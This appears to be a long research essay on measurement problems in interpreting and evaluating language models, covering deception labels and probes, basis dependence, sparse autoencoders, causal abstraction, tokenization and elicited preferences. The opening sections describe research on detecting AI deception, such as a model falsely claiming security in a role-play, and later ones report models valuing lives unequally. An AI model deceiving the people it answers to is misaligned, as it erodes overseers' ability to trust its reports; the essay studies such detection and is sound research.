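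The second is role-play. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who has covered up a security breach and must now answer the president's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When asked who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it often named AI safety researchers. The claim that everything was secure was false, but it is unclear whether the model was trying to mislead anybody.

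The third obstacle is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a belief with one prompt, then label an answer to another prompt as a lie if it contradicts that belief. This treats the change of prompt as a re-encoding that does not affect the belief. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling Gemini to "pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its answers were honest.

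Labelling known falsehoods instead of deception would make examples easier to collect. Smith and colleagues suggest that this could also catch strategic deception, for instance by asking the model follow-up questions and checking its answers. But the same three obstacles apply, because a known falsehood is one that contradicts the model's own belief. A detector of falsehoods would also miss the garrison, which never states anything. Another option is to use cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it plans to deceive. These cases are usually clear, but a probe trained on them may only learn to recognise talk about deception.

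One experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) is designed to check whether a model is hiding a fact before anyone calls its answer a lie. The experimenters tell the model to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". They write that reply themselves, along with yes-or-no answers that gradually narrow the options to one. They ask for the choice at six points in the game, in several neutral wordings, and in a separate version they ask for the option's value instead of its number. If the model settles on an option only when the answers force it to, it had no secret to conceal at the start.

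### Probes under changed wording, format and language

Despite these problems with labels, some deception probes keep working when the format changes. Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

*Rift* (2026) trained probes on one prompt format and tested them on another. The mean AUC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families, where 16 of the 18 transfers were statistically significant. Networks from different families don't share a set of axes, so the researchers described each internal state by its similarity to the states that 48 shared reference texts produce. The signal also carried over between languages, which they consider their best-controlled result. They warn that the transfers between formats and families partly reflect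 prompt structure, and for one model they could not rule out that text length explained the result.

An AUC of 0.82 means that, given one deceptive answer and one honest answer, the probe ranks them in the wrong order about 18% of the time. This is much better than chance, but the probe would make a poor alarm if deception were rare. Suppose a threshold caught 75% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 25% of honest ones. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, the probe would flag about 330 honest answers for every deceptive one it caught.

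The type of deception also matters. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes for particular types, such as evasion and forgery. The probe built for a type was among the three best at detecting it in 8 of 16 cases, compared with the 3 expected if the probes were ranked at random, so the types make some difference. But many probes did well on several types, which suggests that they partly detect something common to all the types. These experiments were only in English, and the comparison between types used one small model, Gemma 2 9B.

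Translating a prompt preserves its meaning, but a model may still deceive more often in one language, so a difference between languages is not always an error in the measure. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) measured, without using probes, how often seven models behaved deceptively in software projects. The overall rates were similar for Chinese and English prompts, but some models differed a lot between the two. A probe should therefore give the same result in both languages when the model behaves the same way in both, and checking that requires reliable labels in each language.

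## Are the features found inside a network facts about the network or about the basis?

A deception probe picks out a direction in a network's internal activity, and writing down a direction requires a set of axes, or *basis*. The obvious choice is one axis per neuron. But in parts of many networks, one can rotate the axes without changing anything the network does. A finding that depends on the axes may therefore be weak evidence about what the network computes.

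### Rotating a layer

Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4) on some input, and the next layer reads them with weights (2, 1). It receives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. If we rotate the axes so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (0.6*a* + 0.8*b*, −0.8*a* + 0.6*b*), the activations become (5, 0). Rotating the weights in the same way gives (2, −1), so the next layer still receives 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10. The rotation doesn't change what the next layer receives on any input, because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged. But both neurons respond to this input before the rotation, and only the first responds after it.

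The rotation is no longer harmless if the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately before the next layer. A rectifier turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). If we rotate first, (3, −4) becomes (−1.4, −4.8), which the rectifier turns into (0, 0). No later weights can then recover the 3. We can still reorder these neurons or rescale them by positive numbers, as in the example of flat minima, but we can't rotate them. Researchers say such a layer has a *privileged basis*.

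In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the neurons inside a layer have privileged axes. The *residual stream*, a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, should not, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices, which can absorb a rotation. Normalisation, which rescales the stream before a layer reads it, is a partial exception. The standard version depends slightly on the axes, because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and scales each coordinate separately.

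The coordinates of the residual stream look different from random directions, though they should look the same if its axes are arbitrary. Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found similar outliers in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 of them among 1,280 coordinates. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are common. The model's kurtosis was far above the value of about 3 expected for random directions, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations.

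They then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing the normalisation with a version that has no preferred axes did not remove them. Rotating a whole trained model barely changed its loss, which ruled out rounding errors. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected the optimiser, Adam, but could not prove it was the cause. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the axes in which the computer stores the weights. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* later reproduced the outliers in a model with 12 million parameters, and found no privileged basis when training used plain gradient descent instead.

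The outliers are therefore a fact about these networks, but they come from the training method. When Elhage and colleagues built random rotations into a model before training, it performed just as well and its residual stream had no outliers.

### Angles between concepts

Researchers often represent a concept as a direction and measure how closely two concepts are related by the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Rotating the space doesn't change the cosine, but stretching one coordinate can. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we double the first coordinate and halve the weights that multiply it, the next layer receives the same total as before, but the directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 3/5.

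Whether a network allows this stretching depends on the part of the network. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) considers the attention mechanism, which compares a *query* from one position in the text with *keys* from others by taking dot products. In the basic form of attention, applying any invertible matrix to the queries and the matching inverse to the keys leaves these dot products unchanged. The cosine between two keys can change, however, so it is not a property of the function the model computes. KeyDiff, a memory-saving method, uses these cosines to decide which stored keys to delete, so it could delete different keys from two models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues dispute that the geometry explains why KeyDiff works, but they don't dispute that it works.

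They sort common measurements by the changes of axes that they survive:

| Change of axes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | How many dimensions the activations span, and whether two subspaces overlap |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | Cosines, and the direction in which activations vary most |
| Rotation only | Lengths and distances |
| Reordering axes and flipping their signs | A penalty on the size of each coordinate |

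Yao and colleagues propose that a claim about a model should remain true under at least the changes that the model's architecture allows at the place where researchers measure it. One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, so the geometry of those weights is a fact about the network we have. Yao and colleagues accept this, but anyone who wants to generalise from that geometry has to show that it recurs in other training runs.

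The same freedom exists at the output. A language model scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) by the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one can apply any invertible matrix to the token vectors, and its inverse transpose to the context vectors, without changing the model's predictions. Ordinary cosines between token vectors are therefore arbitrary, because this transformation can change them.

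Kiho Park and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with a *causal inner product*, a rule for measuring lengths and angles chosen so that concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is French and whether it refers to a woman, are at right angles. In practice they use the inverse of the token vectors' covariance matrix. In the example above, suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated across tokens and each has a variance of 1. Doubling the first coordinate raises its variance to 4, so the new rule divides that coordinate's contribution by 4. The product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is then 4/4 − 1 = 0, the same as before the stretch. The rule for measuring angles changes along with the axes, as does the distance measure in one of the repairs for flatness.

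This makes the angle invariant, but not necessarily informative. Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Satvik Golechha and others that directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly at right angles anyway, and that rescaling by the covariance can produce the same pattern. The covariance also depends on the vocabulary, because it gives every token equal weight.

Whether a concept has a linear direction may be more robust than the angle between that direction and others. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds in either all or none of the models with the same output probabilities.

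### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

Even privileged axes can be hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a new set of directions instead. It is a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary, then tries to rebuild the original list from them. Its training minimises

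reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features,

where λ sets how much sparsity matters. For example, one autoencoder for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 features, of which about 43 are active at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and researchers have since applied it to much larger models.

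Rotating the activations and the dictionary together changes neither term, so the method doesn't need the neurons' axes. But it requires other arbitrary choices, including the dictionary's size and the random seed that sets its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested the effect of the seed by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

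The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers first paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% for Pythia 160M, a small language model, with dictionaries of 32,768 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000.

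The share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly with more runs. With nine seeds for Pythia, it was still about 35% for an average dictionary. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. An older autoencoder design with a different sparsity penalty was more stable, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used it with smaller dictionaries had found over 90% of features shared.

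A feature that makes sense to people may still depend on the random seed. One run contained a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the other run responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a list of the features the model truly uses.

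Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the instability matters less than these percentages suggest. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. In a synthetic model, autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into different features. Two autoencoders might, for instance, find the same plane, which is a fact about the network, but choose different axes within it because their seeds differed.

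### Do larger dictionaries keep splitting features?

A larger dictionary may split a broad feature into several narrower ones. If the splitting stopped at some size, a dictionary of that size could provide a natural list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a list that was unique, complete and made of features that don't divide further. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

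To test completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A feature was new if adding it improved the reconstruction, and a duplicate if adding it made the reconstruction worse. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. Reconstruction error also kept falling as the dictionaries grew, from 2.72 to 1.14 across the whole range of sizes, with a similar number of features active at a time.

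The remaining features mostly represented the same things in finer detail, and some combined several simpler features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but a blue square then activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, adds no information, just as splitting the outcomes of a chess game into a longer list adds no new possibilities. The sparsity penalty still favours the larger dictionary because each object activates only one feature.

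Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included ones for scientists, famous people and Germany. On average, four parts described each feature, though together they accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues found no dictionary size that gave a complete list of indivisible features, and they suggest choosing a size to suit the task. They studied only two models, so they could not rule out that such a list exists or that another method would find it.

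### Matching a network to an algorithm

A list of features doesn't explain how a network uses them. *Causal abstraction* is a way to test whether a network carries out a particular simple algorithm. Suppose a network sees four objects and must answer "yes" if the left pair and the right pair are both matching or both non-matching. One algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. The test works like this:

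1. Choose a part of the network's activity to stand for "the left pair matches".
2. Run the network on A, A, B, C. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no".
3. Run it on another input whose left pair doesn't match, and copy the chosen activity into the first run.
4. The algorithm now has two non-matching pairs, so it answers "yes". Check whether the network does too.

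*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A high score is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the swap shows that the network uses the information.

But many algorithms can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exactly one of the two inputs is true". One algorithm does this by computing "A or B, but not both", and another by computing "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to search all the possible explanations, which they did in two ways.

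First they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that do the whole job when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, and on average 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations. Then they took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In these totals, they ignored trivial differences such as swapping the labels 0 and 1.

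Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but did not make the interpretation unique. These counts treat two circuits that differ by one connection as different explanations, which exaggerates the disagreement. But some of the explanations involve different intermediate steps, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

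Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. That approach is reasonable for someone who wants to correct a particular error. It is less reassuring for an auditor who wants to know whether a network computes "would this help the user?" or "would the overseer approve?", because two explanations could agree on all the tested inputs and disagree on later ones.

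### When any network matches any algorithm

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually re-encode the activations with an *alignment map* before the test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on the matching-pairs task. No groups of neurons in this network corresponded to the algorithm's steps, but rotating one layer revealed the steps.

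The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible map is allowed, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. They mainly assume that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that some activations in each layer lead to each possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

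Roughly, since the activations identify the input, one can define a map that looks up the input and writes the values of the algorithm's variables into the new coordinates. A swap then produces combinations of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. The map can translate each combination back into activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, so the network passes the test even though the map is computing the algorithm.

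Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One set of experiments used sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Anna". The algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. With flexible nonlinear maps, untrained Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly. The two smallest models matched it too, even though they never learn the task.

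Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, so the map had partly memorised the names. In a separate experiment on matching pairs, even nonlinear maps failed to align the network with an algorithm that first copies one of the objects, and scored about 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that these maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

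### Restricting the maps

The simplest reply is to allow only some maps. Geiger and colleagues define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps, which amounts to stating which re-encodings are allowed. Philosophers of computation made similar triviality arguments earlier, and replies to them proposed similar restrictions.

They illustrate the need for a restriction with an example circuit. The circuit computes whether the left pair matches, and it computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without checking the right pair separately. One can still define a new variable, "the first result agrees with the final answer", which is true exactly when the right pair matches. With this variable, the circuit appears to implement the algorithm that checks both pairs. This is like replacing "the enemy attacks" with "the enemy heeds the signal".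 If the results are encoded as 0 and 1, no linear map can produce the new variable from them, so a restriction to linear maps rules this case out.

Besides avoiding triviality, a reason to prefer linear maps is that later parts of the network can probably also easily read any information a linear map can extract. Transformer layers read the residual stream through matrices, so this standard reflects how the network is built. Results from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters also give it some support. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the naming task, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout training.

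But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also perform part of the computation. They could also miss features that are stored nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences this way, though they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues leave the choice of which maps to allow to the researcher's judgement in each case. I think testing every map on new kinds of input, such as unseen names, is a useful second requirement, because it penalises memorisation without assuming that the network's code is linear.

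### Decomposing the weights

Another reply is to decompose the weights, which do the computing, instead of the activations. Reading weights one at a time has the same problem, because it assumes that individual weights are the right units, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes. *Parameter decomposition* instead writes the weights as a sum of learned components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises its aims as faithfulness (the components add up to the original weights), minimality (each input needs only a few of them) and simplicity.

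A simple component of a weight matrix reads one direction and writes another. If we rotate the axes, both directions rotate with them and the component computes the same function, so the description is covariant. The matrix is the sum of its components, but the sum alone doesn't determine what they are. Suppose a layer copies two numbers unchanged. We can split it into a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second, or into parts that copy the two diagonal directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1). If every input lies along one of the diagonals, the second split needs only one part per input while the first needs both, so the inputs determine which axes to use. If inputs point in all directions equally often, there is no reason to prefer either split.

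The first version of the method was slow and sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more practical version, which removes random combinations of the components that an input supposedly doesn't need. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by searching for the combinations that do the most damage, and applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

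They also repeated the test of dictionary size, raising the number of available components from half to four times the usual number. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas in comparable methods based on activations it grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The removal test explains the difference, because if a method split one component into many narrow copies and called only one of them necessary for an input, restoring some of the others would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

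The decomposition is still imperfect. The original model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 when components were removed at random, a level the model had reached after about 27% of its training, and to about 3 when only the most important components remained. A 20-step search for damaging removals changed the model's predictions by a relative entropy of 0.83, but a 160-step search changed them by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack, which leaves open how much it should survive. Finding the same number of components each time also doesn't show that they are the same components, and the sparse autoencoders did badly on that test.

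## Does the division of text into tokens change what a model is said to know or want?

Researchers who judge a language model by its answers don't need to choose axes or components inside the network, but their results still depend on how text is encoded. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a tokenizer converts text into tokens and back. The same text can be divided into tokens in many ways, and a model may respond differently to each.

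### One text, many token sequences

Most language models divide text into tokens using byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The method starts with a vocabulary of single bytes (an English letter takes one byte). It then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of text and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. This always produces the same tokens for a given text, which researchers call its canonical tokenization.

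The vocabulary allows other ways to spell that text. The word "cat" with a space before it can be a single token, or a space followed by "cat", or a space followed by "c" and "at". The number of spellings grows exponentially with the length of the text. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) counts 78 ways to spell "Hello, world" with GPT-2's vocabulary.

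### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, is 2 to the power of the model's average loss in bits per token. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

Suppose two models each need 800 bits to encode the same text of 1,000 bytes. They give the text the same probability, so they predict it equally well. The first model's tokenizer cuts the text into 200 tokens, so its loss is 4 bits per token and its perplexity is 16. The second model's tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens, which gives 3.2 bits per token and a perplexity of about 9.2. The second model looks much better only because the same 800 bits are divided among more tokens.

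Dividing by bytes instead gives 0.8 bits per byte for both models, because both totals are for the same text and its number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer. But the number of bytes changes with the character encoding. A text of 300 Chinese characters usually takes 900 bytes in UTF-8 and 600 in UTF-16, so a total of 720 bits is 0.8 bits per byte in UTF-8 and 1.2 in UTF-16. The total is invariant, but bits per byte is a safe way to compare models only on the same text in the same encoding.

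Even the total can be wrong if it includes only the canonical tokenization. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. When Vieira and colleagues estimated this sum on a sample of Wikipedia text, the loss for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.66 bits per byte to 0.53. It also fell for the three other models they tested, and the ranking of the four stayed the same.

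### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

When a prompt contains the proverb "In the kingdom of the blind, the one-eyed man is king" only up to the third "the", GPT-2 gives "one" a probability of 0.98 of coming next. Adding the space after "the" to the prompt lowers that probability to 0.0000005. In GPT-2's training data, the usual token for "one" included the space before it, so a separate token for the space is strong evidence that the next word is not "one".

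*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) calls this tokenization bias and shows that it affects even a model that has learned the token probabilities perfectly. Suppose a text consists of the letters A and B, starts with A, and has another A after an A 70% of the time. The vocabulary contains AA, A and B, and the tokenizer uses AA whenever it can. The first token is then AA 70% of the time and A 30% of the time. The token A never comes before another A, because the tokenizer would have merged them. So if the prompt is "A", the model gives a second A a probability of zero, when the correct probability is 70%.

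The model would still generate whole texts with the right probabilities. The mistake is to turn the prompt into the token A, which adds the information that no A follows. The exact correction works like this:

1. Find every token sequence that covers the prompt. Such a sequence spells the whole prompt, and only its last token may run past the end.
2. Add up the probabilities of these sequences.
3. Do the same for the prompt plus one more character, and divide the second sum by the first.

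In the example, the tokens AA and A both cover "A", and their probabilities add up to 1. Only the token AA covers "AA" with nonzero probability, and that probability is 0.7. Dividing 0.7 by 1 gives the correct ratio, 0.7.

Real prompts have many more covering sequences. Vieira and colleagues count 36,608 for "Hello, worl", but one of them, ending in the token for "world", has 98% of the probability. Keeping only the most probable sequences therefore gives a good approximation. A cruder fix, called token healing, removes the prompt's last token and has the model generate a replacement that starts with the same characters. It fails on this prompt because the last token is "l" and the model puts the same "l" back. The exact correction improved performance by 18% when Phan and colleagues applied it to filling gaps in computer programs.

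English speakers can mostly avoid the problem by ending prompts with a complete word and no space, but that advice is less useful in some other languages. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, found that between 14 and 25% of word boundaries in Chinese text fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. They asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the first part of the repetition, stopping at the end of a word but in the middle of a token. Accuracy was 60 to 95% lower than with prompts that stopped at the end of a token, and larger models did no better. One of the exact methods restored accuracy to 100%, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the raw answers that these models can't copy a sentence.

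### What a model can do with unusual tokens

Zheng and colleagues tested models on token sequences that they would never normally see. They took 20 benchmarks, mostly in English, and replaced the canonical tokens in each question with a random alternative or with single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. The table gives the share of its usual score that each model kept:

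| Model | Tests | Random tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Zheng and colleagues | 93% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zheng and colleagues | 88% | 79% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Zheng and colleagues | 73% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 89% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 76% | 59% |

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing also earns points. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, Llama's score fell from 68% to 44% when its input was split into single characters. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

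Dividing text into tokens in an unusual way can also raise a score. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without further training. The lower figure measures the model together with its usual tokenizer and understates what the trained network can do.

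The robustness seems to come from training models to follow instructions. Models without that training produced nonsense when the prompt was split into single characters, although they sometimes showed that they had understood it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model treat the odd tokens as spelling mistakes. A model trained only to continue text would imitate the mistakes, while one trained to answer questions would reply in normal English. If so, anyone who judged the models only by their fluency would mistake a difference in habits for a difference in knowledge.

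### Inferring preferences from forced choices

Tests of what a model wants involve more conventions, because the tester must also choose the order of the options, their labels and the wording of the question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they put each pair in both orders.

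They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

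The choices of larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. (This rate compares quantities with equal utility, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale.)

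They also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on the prompt. The utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, or replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". Changing the capitalisation and spacing, which also changes the tokens, made little difference either.

### Does always choosing "A" mean indifference?

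The order of the options affected some answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference. When they averaged over the two orders, such answers became a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities predicted other choices much better.

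A bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern. Suppose the model adds a bonus of 1 to the utility of whichever option comes first. If the car is worth 0.4 more than the money, the model picks the first option in both orders, even though it prefers the car. Averaging the two orders records this as indifference. The better predictions don't show which explanation is right, since averaging would improve them whether the order effect came from indifference or bias. A more informative test would vary the amount of money in small steps. If the model switched to the money at $2,000 when the money came first, and at $5,000 when it came second, the gap would measure the bias, and the point of true indifference would lie in between.

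Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, show that a model can be biased by the order of the options and still prefer some of them to others. They asked five models to choose between pairs of names, numbers or fictional cities, using 50 wordings of the question and both orders. All five chose the larger number 70 to 79% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two names 82% of the time, so in at least 64% of cases it must have chosen whichever name came first. Yet it chose the name more popular among babies born in 2020 in 65% of comparisons. When order didn't decide the choice, it must therefore have chosen the more popular name about nine times out of ten.

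The direction of the bias also varied. GPT-5 Mini showed almost no order effect with names, but with cities it chose the first option only 39% of the time. Rewording the question strengthened or weakened some tastes, usually for no reason that Blumer and colleagues could see. A single fixed habit for expressing indifference doesn't easily explain these results.

Researchers also disagree about whether such biases come from an option's position or its label. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which labels mattered more, and another in which GPT-4 chose one slot up to 91.67% of the time until the experimenters averaged over 32 versions of the prompt. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a model picked the best of several images, which were labeled with arbitrary codes instead of letters. It chose the first image 51.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% expected by chance, so position alone was enough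 to cause the bias. Order matters much less in some other tests. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), being listed first raised an answer's share by only 2.1 percentage points, and models gave the same answer in all 33 trials for 83% of questions.

### Adding a neutral option

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) changed the format of survey questions about values by reversing the scale or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of average human answers across countries.

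They then asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it ranked some countries above others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

A neutral option adds an answer that the model didn't have before, so it changes more than the notation. Someone with a very slight preference might reasonably choose it, but a ten-to-one exchange rate is not a slight preference, so the two results conflict. Perhaps the forced choice produces a ranking where there is almost no preference. Or perhaps training has taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, and the forced choice reveals a preference that it doesn't express when it can answer neutrally. Mazeika and colleagues expected a model to deny such preferences if someone asked directly. Asking more questions of either kind wouldn't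 easily show which explanation is right. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, and they don't claim that such evaluations are worthless.

### What would make a preference the model's own?

A preference belongs to the model rather than the prompt if it stays the same under every change that leaves the question's meaning intact. For a choice between two outcomes, these changes include reordering or relabeling the outcomes, rewording or translating the question, and dividing the text into different tokens. Researchers should report how often the choice stays the same under each change, as well as the average across all versions, because an average of 50% could come from a model that has no preference or from one that always picks the outcome listed first.

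Changing the task, however, can change how a model ranks some outcomes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but with no task it did so for none. In a similar test with countries, changing the context had a much larger effect than rewording the question.

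Trhlik and colleagues also report that the ratio between two outcomes' utilities typically changed by a factor of 2.47 across contexts. Unlike the changes in rank, that figure depends on their decision to give "no change" a utility of zero, just as a ratio of temperatures depends on the zero of the scale.

A ghostwriter also expresses different opinions in an essay and a Reddit post, so these shifts don't prove that the model has no preferences of its own. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the model's preferences had changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. Leaving out the task doesn't reveal the true preferences either, since they found that the "neutral" prompt produced a formal, essay-like style and was often an outlier. A claim about what a model wants should therefore specify the contexts tested.

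A preference should also affect more than a model's answers to questions about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these were still questions about what to choose.

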